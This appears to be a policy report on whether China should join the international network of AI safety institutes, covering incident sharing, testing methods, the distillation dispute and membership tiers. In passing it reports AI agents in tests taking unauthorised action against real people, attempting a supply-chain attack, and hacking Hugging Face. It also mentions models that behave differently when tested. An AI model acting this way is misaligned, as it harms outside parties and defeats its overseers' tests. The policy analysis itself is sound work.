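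Some of the most useful information about accidents is public anyway. UK AISI disclosed that during one of its routine cyber tests, AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October it published a further study of why one of the models involved, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a software supply-chain attack. It also described how it had changed its security. A laboratory in Shanghai that runs similar tests can use these accounts to check its own precautions. If such an accident happened in Shanghai, British testers would depend on the laboratory or the Chinese government to publish an equally frank account.

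Membership in the Network would not make incident reporting compulsory. In October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a new international body to keep a registry of serious incidents and set standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). They evidently thought existing arrangements were inadequate. A month earlier, six American companies had signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures, but it had no formal means of enforcement. The lack of reliable reporting therefore extends well beyond China, and admitting China to the Network would do little to fix it.

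#### Agreed methods

China loses little information about methods, because the Network publishes its guidance and explicitly wants evaluators outside its membership to use it. China does lose a say in what the guidance contains. This has mattered little so far, since the guidance is mostly sensible advice that Chinese testers would probably have accepted. It may matter more when the members turn to AI agents, where they still disagree about basic questions such as how to test a whole system instead of the model inside it.

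China's absence also leaves the members without regular input from people who test Chinese models when they write their advice. UK AISI has acknowledged that its tests probably slightly underestimate the full ability of open-weight models, since it did not try to tune its methods to each one. Chinese testers could help with that tuning. They publish a good deal, though, and foreign institutes can read their papers and invite them to workshops, so membership would mainly make the exchange more regular.

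#### Influence on Chinese developers

Foreign governments would probably most like to change how Chinese companies release their models. Kimi K3, for example, readily attempts cyberattacks. Developers would have to do more before release than improve a model's refusals, which people who have the weights can often remove. They could take steps such as testing for dangerous abilities, removing dangerous material from the training data or delaying publication.

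Outside research can help Chinese developers choose safeguards. In October, UK AISI found that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, though further training might undo it. Moonshot and DeepSeek can read this research even though China is not a member of the network.

Chinese companies may see no reason to act on the Network's public guidance. Membership could influence them indirectly if people from CAICT helped to write the Network's methods and then used them in Chinese standards, which companies might have to follow. An official who has helped to write a method is likely to understand it better and defend it more readily at home. But this would work only if the Chinese government already wanted stricter testing, in which case CAICT could adopt much of the public guidance without membership.

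### The case that it matters little

Sceptics can make a strong case that China's absence hardly matters. The Network's members share little with one another that they do not also make public, and they handle their most sensitive work in smaller groups. Even supporters of the Network want to limit what it shares. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) argues that the British and American institutes should withhold some kinds of information from the other members.

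Foreign testers also haven't needed Beijing's permission to study Chinese models. CAISI had tested DeepSeek V3.1 and Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking well before the two institutes examined Kimi K3. On this view, a Chinese seat would add considerable suspicion to the meetings and provide information that members can mostly get themselves.

#### Britain's loss of early access

Britain's experience in 2026 supports the sceptics. Britain coordinates the Network, has the best-funded institute and is one of the United States' closest allies. Yet for a time the American government asked companies to keep new models from British testers.

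An earlier warning came on 12 June, when the US government barred all non-US nationals, including those who defend allied countries' computer systems, from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It lifted the ban less than three weeks later, as described in Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American officials had reviewed them (Reuters, via CNA, *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a senior official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure first (Mint, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). A British official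 confirmed the report to Bloomberg (via Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

The effect on Britain was uneven. Henry de Zoete, the director of UK AISI, had told a parliamentary committee earlier in September that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's new Mythos 5.1. But Kelly (2026) also reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that his institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision, so it is unclear whether the White House's request was the reason.

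The American government then changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that companies could again give Britain early access to their models, according to a Reuters story in The Business Times, *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was confident that this would continue, but said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

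The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that Narayan credited weeks of talks with the American government and the companies, some held at a gathering King Charles hosted in Scotland. He did not mention the Network. Britain's access depends on voluntary agreements with individual companies, and its membership in the Network and role as coordinator did not protect that access when Washington objected.

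If Britain cannot count on early access to American models, China certainly could not expect it by joining the Network. Beijing could also stop Moonshot from giving an unreleased model to foreign testers, as Washington temporarily discouraged American companies from doing. The episode is weaker evidence about joint tests and common methods, because the White House's request concerned unreleased models, which the Network had never promised to share. There is no sign that the request interrupted the members' other work.

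#### Where the argument is weakest

The sceptics are right about most of what the Network now offers. Their claim that outsiders can test Chinese models adequately by themselves is weaker, because it depends on how long open models take to match the best closed ones. That delay gives defenders time to use the strongest models to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download a similarly capable model. UK AISI estimated the delay at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. If it keeps shrinking, tests that start after release will leave defenders less time to act on the results.

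The published tests also leave much uncovered. UK AISI warned that its findings about hacking did not apply to other abilities, so they can't be used to judge whether the same Chinese models could help someone make a biological weapon. Outsiders can test for that once they have the weights, but by then the weights are available to everyone else too.

Above all, Chinese companies do not have to publish their weights. If Moonshot or DeepSeek kept its best model private, foreign testers could only ever test it through the company's service, as they did in the week before 27 July, and would have to choose tests that worked that way. They could still measure a good deal, but they could not run the model on their own machines or remove its safeguards themselves. For that they would need the company's consent, or a Chinese institute that had access and was willing to share its findings.

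## What could be shared with China, and at what risk?

Other governments could, at little risk, work with Chinese institutions on definitions of AI incidents and general testing software, and much of that software is already public. Methods for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities are riskier to share, and test questions about weapons are riskier still. Critics of cooperation doubt that officials can keep these categories separate in practice, and suspect that China would use the talks for other purposes.

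### The security case

One technical argument against cooperation is that safety research often improves AI systems in other ways. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and its developer trains it to give the kind they prefer. This can make a model safer, but it also improves its performance. Thurnherr points out that safer systems are also more reliable, so safety research is hard to separate from capabilities research. An American official who believes the United States is ahead may reasonably fear that shared research would help China more.

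Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, identified two ways that participants in unofficial talks could give away sensitive information through conversation alone. A participant might pass on knowledge of how to build systems with greater offensive abilities, which they call proliferation. Or a participant might reveal how capable a country's systems already are without explaining how they work. Even an offhand remark that a model still fails at some step of a task could reveal this.

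Sharing test material raises the same problem more acutely. To find out whether a model can help someone make a weapon, testers need questions and correct answers about making weapons, and a terrorist could use a leaked copy. Thurnherr adds that leaked results might point a competitor or criminal towards research they would not otherwise have thought promising.

Sharing might also lead companies to give the institutes less information. Thurnherr, writing about the Network's existing members, argued that if the British or American institute passed on commercial secrets too widely, companies with no legal duty to provide information might stop providing it. They would presumably object much more strongly to a Chinese recipient. CAISI depends on voluntary agreements with American developers, so it could lose much of its ability to test unreleased models.

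Kimmel attributes the last argument, that China uses talks to buy time, to unnamed hawks. He thinks both governments may sometimes want talks that lead to no action, for instance to have something to announce after a quarrelsome meeting. But delay helps China only if the United States holds back during talks, and this autumn it didn't. The Commerce Department tightened its chip rules on 15 November, four days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

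### The distillation accusation

On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), according to dpa-AFX's *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms On Theft Of American AI Capabilities* (2026). They said the companies had targeted Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok since at least late 2024.

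Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is often a legitimate way to make smaller, cheaper models, as Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* explains. The agencies objected to how the Chinese companies got the answers. They described large networks of fraudulent accounts, bulk automated queries, prompts designed to make the models reveal hidden reasoning, and teams of developers sharing premium subscriptions bought in bulk.

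The agencies also said that the copying took place "likely with Chinese government awareness" and that it improved military and hacking capabilities that China could use against the United States and its allies. Rozen and Vicens (2026), in *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology*, cited an earlier Reuters report that Chinese military researchers had used the outputs of leading American models to train Chinese systems. Two days after the agencies' accusation, Anthropic alleged that some Chinese laboratories had routed their users to Claude and captured the exchanges as training data. It said some of these users came from China's armed forces and defence companies, and had entered sensitive surveillance data and weapons plans.

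China rejected the accusation on 9 September. The commerce ministry called it groundless and said developers everywhere, including American ones, used distillation. It threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used the issue as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry also accused Washington of seeking a monopoly over computing power, Chen and Li reported in the Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026). Mao Ning, the foreign ministry spokeswoman, attributed China's progress in AI to its own technological strength.

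In the remarks that AP carried, neither ministry answered the specific claim about fraudulent accounts. Defending distillation as normal is also different from denying that it happened. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in the dispute, and American officials made such accusations before both of the year's state visits, in April and September.

If the accusation is correct, it is strong evidence that Chinese companies will take what they can from American models. It is weaker evidence against safety talks, because the companies allegedly copied through customer accounts, and refusing to hold talks would not have stopped them. But the critics can point out that leaders of Zhipu and StepFun have signed IDAIS statements, and that Zhipu and MiniMax have signed the safety commitments from the Seoul summit. A company's signature on a safety statement is therefore little reason to trust it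 with technology.

The American response could also make safety testing harder. The agencies advised AI companies to look for unusual, coordinated use of their models and to switch suspected copiers to weaker models, although they admitted that this might affect legitimate users. Outside safety testers also send models large numbers of unusual questions. If a company mistook a tester for a copier, the tester might unknowingly measure the weaker model.

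#### The argument in Congress

In the spring, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, and Andrew Garbarino, chairman of the House homeland security committee, announced a joint investigation of Chinese AI models. Garbarino said the Communist Party was trying to turn American breakthroughs into "Beijing's strategic advantage", according to Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*. Their report, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, came out on 20 November.

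Both men were objecting to American companies' use of Chinese products. They could hold that view and still want the two governments to warn each other about accidents, so their statements do not show that they oppose dialogue. The think-tank analyst Bill Drexel came closer to opposing it with his warning after Bletchley.

Some Democrats have openly asked for talks. On 18 September, 29 members of the House urged the administration to hold a "sustained and substantive" dialogue with China to reduce the risk of miscalculation and deal with dangers that neither country could manage alone (Anews, *US House Democrats urge Trump administration for AI diplomacy with China*, 2026). In November, James Walkinshaw, a Democrat from Virginia, said the Chinese Communist Party did not want rogue AI agents hacking its water authorities "any more than we do" (Robles and DiMolfetta, *Ongoing AI dialogue with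 China is necessary in coming Congress*, 2026).

Walkinshaw's argument is probably the best reply to the hawks, because it relies on China's self-interest and does not require trusting Beijing. It works only where the two countries' interests coincide. A hawk could accept it as a reason for an incident hotline and still oppose joint research.

### China's fear of containment

Chinese officials and state-affiliated media are also suspicious of US motives. Before the September talks, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that AI safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) attributes this fear to Washington's use of national security to justify blacklists and export controls, which has led Chinese officials to expect it to use AI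 safety in the same way. When President Xi called in July for AI to remain under human control, he also opposed "overstretching the national security concept".

American proposals on AI safety can look to the Chinese like attempts to hold China back. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a global slowdown in AI development. He also advocated blocking sales of chipmaking equipment to China and cracking down on distillation, chip smuggling and Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, in the Hindustan Times, cites an estimate that China has a seventh of America's computing power. A slowdown on those terms would keep China behind for as long as it lasted, and Chinese state media called the proposal a ploy.

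American leaders did little to reassure them. Trump rejected the slowdown, saying the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way. Days earlier Bessent, who was about to lead the American side in the AI talks, had said China could "never get ahead" of the United States.

China may also see less need for a slowdown. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, argues that Chinese companies, which are short of computing power, think AI is still far from improving itself fast enough for people to lose control of it. Chinese policymakers seem to agree, and worry more about deepfakes of political leaders, social unrest and what chatbots say about Taiwan. If Chan is right, a slowdown would require China to give up progress now to prevent a danger it considers distant. But he sees some signs that Beijing is taking large-scale threats more seriously, especially cyberattacks.

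Cooperation would carry technical risks for China too. A foreign tester might discover how far a Chinese model lags behind. An inspector in a Chinese data centre might see which chips it uses, and American officials who enforce export controls would want that information.

Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, was not optimistic that the September summit would produce more than a statement of principles. He thought concrete joint steps might first need "some accident or crisis". The two presidents then agreed to set up an incident channel, which was somewhat more than he expected.

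### Which kinds of cooperation are safest?

Both governments' fears depend on what the two sides would do together. Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of technical work on the same four risks. They asked whether cooperation in each area could advance the most capable AI systems everywhere or help a rival catch up. They also asked whether it could expose other sensitive information, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid or networks, or let a partner cause harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

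The first area is the verification of claims about an AI system or the computers it runs on. Protocols are written procedures and standards, including definitions of incidents. Infrastructure covers shared software and computers for safety research, and the fourth area is evaluations. Bucknall and colleagues rated the risks as follows:

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Allows deliberate harm |
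|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" concludes that verification and protocols are less challenging areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations. It does not rank all four areas or advise rivals to avoid the harder two. The finding is a problem for anyone who wants China in the Network, because the Network works mainly on evaluations. But the Network's best-practice guide counts as a protocol under the paper's categories, so helping to write the next one would be among the safer contributions a Chinese institution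 could make.

Protocols got the lowest risk ratings because they mostly consist of common knowledge. The danger is more political, since governments and companies have sometimes used international standards to favour their own industries.

Verification did well for a different reason. A good method confirms one claim and reveals little else. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries may fly over one another's territory using only certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The favourable rating fits research on verification methods better than their use, because inspectors who enter a data centre to count its chips may also see its security systems. Rivals who build a verification tool together might also hide flaws in it that let them fake compliance, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find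 the flaws.

These ratings come from researchers who mostly want cooperation to work. Two of them belong to the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS, and Yoshua Bengio is also an author. They rate nothing worse than "moderate", and a security official might well be harsher. They chose not to assess the benefits of each area, so a low rating does not by itself show that a project is worth doing.

American and Chinese researchers already collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries, and since 2017 American papers on AI safety have had more co-authors from China than from any other foreign country. Some of what is discussed in an official exchange would therefore have reached the other side anyway, so the exchange adds less risk than a list of everything discussed would suggest.

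The United States has also knowingly helped a rival with safety before. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without permission. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Few AI safety methods can be explained as easily without revealing sensitive information about the AI systems they protect.

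### Which risks do both countries recognise?

A subject may be safe to discuss but interest only one side. In *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground in 30 Chinese and 14 American government and company documents collected in April 2024. They labelled the risks and policies mentioned in each passage, using a scheme adapted from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies. They then graded the overlap between the two countries on each subject as strong, moderate or weak.

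They found strong or moderate overlap on several subjects, including the transparency of algorithms and the reliability of AI systems. The two studies can lead to different conclusions about the same subject, such as reliability. Both countries want reliable AI, which makes it a natural subject for talks. But armies and companies want it as much as safety researchers do, so joint work could easily improve a rival's systems. The two countries could more safely discuss how to report failures than how to prevent them.

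The comparison has become dated since 2024. Its American half relied on President Biden's executive order on AI, which has since been revoked. In China, the analyst Poe Zhao noted in The Indian Express article *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the latest version of the government's safety framework covers dangers such as models breaking out of test environments. Chinese documents have therefore probably moved closer to Western safety researchers' concerns about extreme risks.

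Documents also do not always reflect behaviour. Concordia AI found that only five of China's ten leading model developers had reported safety test results with any release over the past year. Kimmel polled seven former American officials, partly on topics taken from Siddiqui and colleagues, and they saw little chance of progress on most subjects.

### Sorting four items by risk

Suppose UK AISI and CAICT, a Chinese government think tank, wanted to compare how they test models for dangerous abilities. The British officials would have to decide whether to share each of their definition of an AI incident, their testing software, their methods for eliciting a model's capabilities, and their test questions about weapons.

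The definition of an incident is the easiest thing to share. The two institutes would need to settle how much financial or physical damage counts as an incident, and what it means for an AI system to have caused it, but they could do this without revealing any secrets. Thurnherr places incident definitions among the "no brainers" that the British and American institutes should share by default with the Network, and the same reasoning applies to China. The American and Chinese governments will need a definition for their new incident channel in any case. Detailed reports of actual incidents are riskier to share. An account of how hackers got into an AI company could help someone steal its models, and Thurnherr would not share such reports by default even with the Network.

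Evaluation software is nearly as easy to share, since the Shanghai AI Laboratory already uses UK AISI's Inspect. Although Bucknall and colleagues consider shared infrastructure fairly risky in general, they think high-level tools like Inspect probably don't expose sensitive information. A shared computing cluster would be much harder to justify, because a partner could use it to train a dangerous system. If Chinese engineers wrote part of the software, the British would also need to check their code for backdoors.

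Capability elicitation is harder to classify, because a technique that improves a model's score in a test may also improve the model in use. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks. Testers can use this instruction, but developers have also built it into some of their products. Thurnherr puts detailed evaluation methods, including elicitation, in a "gray area" where institutes should decide case by case. Guest and Williams are a little more permissive. Their IAPS list of safe topics for unofficial talks includes technical details of tests for abilities that could help a misaligned system evade oversight.

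The risk probably depends most on the level of detail shared. According to UK AISI, the Network's public guide already gives general advice on elicitation, so British testers would lose nothing by discussing that advice with CAICT. A tested set of prompts that gets a particular model to bypass its safeguards and carry out a cyberattack is far more sensitive. If the American agencies are right about distillation, such prompts could also help a company extract restricted abilities from an American model and train its own model on the answers. The British could reasonably share the general method and keep the prompts private.

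The weapons questions are the most dangerous of the four to share. China already has nuclear weapons and advanced laboratories, so the main worry is probably that copies would spread to people who have neither. The choice of questions might also reveal which steps Western experts consider the hardest. A leak to developers would spoil the questions as a test.

In *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, proposes sorting information from biological safety tests into what companies should publish, disclose only to trusted experts, or keep private. Information would move to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that sharing it will do no harm. Detailed questions about weapons would be unlikely to meet that standard for a Chinese institute, and perhaps for several Network members.

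UK AISI and CAICT could still compare results without exchanging questions. Each could write its own test, run it on the same open-weight Chinese model and share the score with a margin of error. In an example from ISED, a score of 83 per cent on 100 questions represents a range of 74 to 89 per cent, so another model's score of 87 per cent might not reflect a real difference. Two separately written tests would allow only a rough comparison, but they would reveal a disagreement that needed explaining if one institute found the model nearly harmless and the other found it highly capable.

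### The Canadian case for selective disclosure

The Canadian institute's rule is to be open by default but hold back sensitive details, so evaluators must decide what to offer in their place. In a July 2026 post, ISED advises evaluators who cannot publish a set of questions to explain how they created and checked it, and perhaps to provide invented examples. Readers can then judge the test's quality without learning how to make a weapon.

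What can be shared depends on the audience. ISED distinguishes the public from trusted actors, such as governments and Network members, who may receive more sensitive material under controls. Developers are a third audience, because they may need to know exactly how a tester got past their safeguards in order to fix them.

ISED does not mention China, but under its categories CAICT, as an outsider to the Network, would by default get only what the public gets. Moonshot, as the developer of Kimi K3, would have a claim to the details of any weakness that British testers found in the model. A Chinese company accused of copying American technology could therefore receive more from UK AISI than the Chinese government's own testers. This would make some sense, since Moonshot is the one that can repair the model and the details concern its own product. But a method that defeats Kimi K3's safeguards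 may also work on American models, so the testers would have to check for that before sharing it.

The less an institute discloses about a test, the harder it is for sceptical foreigners to accept the result. If UK AISI announced that a Chinese model could help someone make a pathogen but would not show its questions, Chinese officials could say that the test was unfair, and outsiders would struggle to tell who was right. Following ISED's advice that evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer would help a little. CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory both have interests that readers should know about, and they could state these without revealing secrets.

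A technical solution would let a tester run private questions on a private model without either side seeing the other's material. Bucknall and colleagues mention early demonstrations of secure environments that keep test data private. But *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods do not adequately protect both sides and protect evaluators' secrets especially poorly.

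## How could the network deal with China's absence?

The most workable option is probably a small, fixed-term working group on testing AI agents, with a Chinese laboratory as an observer. Full membership would need American consent, which is unlikely. Testing Chinese models from outside needs nobody's consent, but it leaves the Network's members without a partner in China to compare results with. The members have announced no plan to involve China.

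The options differ in who would have to agree, what the two sides would exchange, what could leak and what the members would gain:

| Option | Who must agree | What they would exchange | What could leak | What it would buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing from outside | Nobody new | Nothing | Test questions sent to a developer's servers | Evidence about models already on sale |
| Full membership | All ten members and Beijing | Whatever members share with one another | Unpublished test methods | Comparable results, and methods that China helped to write |
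| China as an associate | All ten members, who must first create tiers, and Beijing | Selected material | Whatever the working groups handle | A government contact without a vote |
| Chinese institutions as observers | The members, with Beijing's tacit approval | Expert advice on particular projects | Drafts and sample tasks | Knowledge of how Chinese models behave |
| One fixed-term group | The members taking part, if the others don't object | Material for one project | That project's material | A trial that ends by itself |
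| Britain or Singapore as go-between | That member, China, and whoever supplied the information | Messages and the go-between's own findings | Other members' information | Quick warnings |
| Public guidance | Nobody new | Published methods | Nothing that isn't public | Common methods, if Chinese testers adopt them |
| The UN panel | The panel and the institutes that brief it | Published evidence | Very little | Wider acceptance of the methods |
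| Official US-China talks | Washington and Beijing | Testing practices and incident warnings | Whatever either side chooses to reveal | Political approval for technical contact |

### What Washington and Beijing would accept

If the members still act by consensus, the United States could block any decision that needs all ten to agree. On 19 November 2026, Trump told the leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The Network's guidance does not regulate anyone, so this objection applies more to a UN body than to a group of testers. His administration may also prefer to deal with China directly.

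Britain would take a risk if it organised something over American objections, because the White House could again ask American companies to withhold new models from British testers.

China is likely to object to any status that looks second-class. The 16 Chinese scientific societies that condemned "small circles" in April also wanted all countries to participate equally in AI research and governance, Xinhua reported. Several Chinese groups boycotted NeurIPS 2026 because it barred some Chinese scholars, according to CoinGeek's *Chinese groups push for neutral global AI governance*. The Network's members met alongside NeurIPS in 2025. If they invited Chinese testers to a similar session there, the location alone might keep the testers away.

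But China accepted an invitation that covered only part of the Bletchley summit, and individual Chinese experts reportedly joined some of the meetings in San Francisco. Beijing will probably accept unequal treatment of a laboratory or a professor more readily than unequal treatment of the Chinese state. Even a laboratory would need some sign of approval from Beijing. At a Brookings discussion in October, Kyle Chan stressed the importance of a "green light from the top in China", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

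### Outside testing or full membership

If the members carry on as they are, they will keep learning about Chinese models after release. As the models grow, fewer members may be able to study them. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the internal numbers set during training. At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, more than a typical server with eight AI chips can hold. Britain and the United States can afford such equipment, but a small institute might have to rely on British or American results.

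Chinese models are also catching up. China Daily cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best of them scored about 3 per cent below their American rivals on benchmarks in October, compared with 15 per cent earlier in the year. General benchmarks are a poor guide to danger, and Kimi K3 was much further behind at hacking. Still, the smaller the gap, the more the members would gain from early notice of new Chinese models, which outside testing cannot provide.

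Full membership would give Chinese testers the same access and say as everyone else. Under a consensus rule, China could hold up guidance it disliked. CSIS proposed that members' influence should eventually reflect the money, staff and expertise they contribute. The proposal was meant to reward the American and British institutes, but it would also make China one of the most powerful members if Beijing chose to invest.

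If China joined, the existing members would probably move more of their sensitive work into smaller groups. In May 2026 the British and Australian institutes agreed to share information on frontier capabilities and research findings, with the possibility of staff exchanges, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. China might therefore gain a seat but be excluded from the most useful discussions. That would limit the security risk of full membership, but also greatly reduce its value.

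### Core, associate and observer members

Before the 2024 San Francisco meeting, Adan and colleagues proposed dividing the Network into three tiers so that its members would not have to choose between admitting China fully and excluding it.

Core members would be countries with an established AI safety institute or something equivalent. They would vote, lead working groups and have access to everything the Network shares. In return, they would help run the Network, for example by hosting meetings, and would need strong cybersecurity.

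Associate members would be countries whose governments had only begun to work on AI safety. They could join working groups, receive selected material and sit in on some decisions without voting. China's work is more advanced than that, but Adan and colleagues would also use this tier for capable countries that core members hesitate to work with closely because of weak cybersecurity or geopolitics. They compared this arrangement to China's partial invitation to the Bletchley summit.

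Observers could be other governments, international organisations, universities, companies or individuals. They would advise particular working groups and see some of the shared material, but would have no formal role in decisions.

The associate tier has two political problems. As an associate, China would rank below Singapore and South Korea in a forum about frontier AI, and Chinese diplomats would have to defend that at home. The criteria might also demote an existing member. Kenya had no institute when it joined, and unless it has since set up an equivalent body, it would qualify only as an associate. Kenya would have little reason to agree to this just to let China in.

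#### Which Chinese observers?

The observer tier avoids the question of the Chinese government's rank. As observers, Adan and colleagues suggested Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue Lan and Qiqi Gao, who had all co-written a paper on extreme AI risks with Western scientists. They also suggested a university centre, Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, and two technical groups, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT.

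Of these candidates, Yao or Xue could explain Chinese thinking and carry ideas back to officials, but as individual professors they would not bring a testing team. Xue's Tsinghua institute works on policy and publishes news of CnAISDA's meetings, so admitting it would come close to admitting CnAISDA under another name. CAICT has testers, but it belongs to a ministry, and American officials would reasonably regard it as part of the Chinese government.

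The Shanghai AI Laboratory has the technical skill and some distance from the ministries, though it receives state support and trains its own models. The rules that Adan and colleagues proposed for AI companies would suit it well. Under these rules, members would invite a company only to groups that needed its expertise and in which it was less likely to gain undue influence. They might limit it to certain meetings and could require it to keep published safety commitments before it became an observer.

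China has recently welcomed this kind of institutional membership elsewhere. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai is a founding member of a UN-promoted network on AI capacity building, and a Chinese envoy publicly congratulated it in July, Xinhua reported. However, a laboratory invited into the Network as an observer would not have the standing of a founding member.

### Bodies that rivals already share

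Adan and colleagues point out that tiered membership is common, and name the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) among their examples. The United States and China belong to both.

ISO admits one national standards body per country. The American body is a private non-profit and the Chinese one is a government agency, but they have equal votes on standards in the committees they both join. ISO also has lesser categories of membership for countries that mainly want to follow the work. The same rule of one body per country would help the network with China, because Beijing would have to decide whether CnAISDA, CAICT or another body represented it.

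The comparison with ISO fails when the network moves from writing methods to using them. ISO's members negotiate a text that everyone can eventually read, and they don't need to show one another an unreleased product or explain how to defeat its safeguards. An ISO standard also commonly takes about three years to develop, during which several generations of AI models are released and replaced.

FATF, which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, is a better precedent for a lower tier. It made China an observer in 2005 and a full member in 2007, after assessors had examined China's laws and practice. So China has accepted second-class status in a Western-founded body when that status led to full membership. Publishing conditions for promotion would make observer status in the Network easier for Beijing to accept, but harder for Washington.

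Adan and colleagues also credit FATF with helping national financial intelligence units exchange information securely, but a separate association, the Egmont Group, runs the secure system. China stayed outside the Egmont Group long after joining FATF, so rivals can evidently share a body that sets standards without sharing a channel for confidential cases. The Network could likewise share test methods with China but not test results.

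But FATF has power that the Network lacks. When it lists a country as high-risk, foreign banks become wary of doing business there, so governments want to join and to satisfy its assessors. A Chinese AI company loses little if the Network ignores it. FATF also suspended Russia in 2023 because of the war in Ukraine, so membership does not always survive a crisis.

The American and Chinese militaries have a narrow working group that could serve as an example. According to Global Times, they met in Hawaii in May 2026 and in Shanghai in November to review how well both had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and they chose the topics for the 2027 meeting. The talks have lasted because the subject is small and both sides want to avoid collisions, although China cancelled them in 2022 over Taiwan. Each navy can also see what the other's ships do, whereas a tester in London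 would need a Shanghai laboratory's records to see how it obtained a score.

Finlay looks to two larger organizations as examples, the UN's civil aviation agency (ICAO) and the European physics laboratory CERN. Countries had a strong reason to join ICAO, because each can refuse foreign aircraft entry to its airspace. That reason applies less to AI, because open-weight models can cross borders without a government's permission. CERN's scientists publish their results and do no military work, so its members worry much less about what a rival might learn than countries working together on AI would.

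### A trial group on AI agents

Adan and colleagues thought temporary, single-project groups were particularly suitable for including Chinese research institutions. If the cooperation went badly, the trouble would end with the project, and the members would know more when choosing participants for the next one.

Such a group would need less agreement than a new system of tiers. Companies and civil society groups attended the Network's meeting in Seoul, so the members already let outsiders into some of their work. A few willing members could invite a Chinese laboratory to join one project without the United States taking part. They would still want the United States to tolerate the project so that they could keep their access to American models.

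Testing AI agents is a good subject for a trial because the Network plans to work on it next and has settled few of the methods. It is also urgent because in July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents acting on their own hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. At the Brookings discussion, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges on how to test for loss of control and how to test systems that behave differently when they recognise a test. He also asked how to build sandboxes that can contain these models. Laboratories in China and the United States need the answers, and neither country would have to accept limits on its AI development to discuss them.

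#### How it might work

Singapore, Britain and Japan together led the Network's earlier exercise on agents. They could form a one-year group, chaired by Singapore, and invite the Shanghai AI Laboratory as an observer. The group would write guidance on recording and scoring agent tests, using only harmless invented tasks and open-weight models that anyone can download.

| | Gives | Gets | Withholds |
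|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Its scores and full test records, advice on running Chinese models, tasks in Chinese | Draft guidance, sample tasks, the other teams' scores and records | Its private test questions, results from its own unreleased models, anything Chinese regulators have told it |
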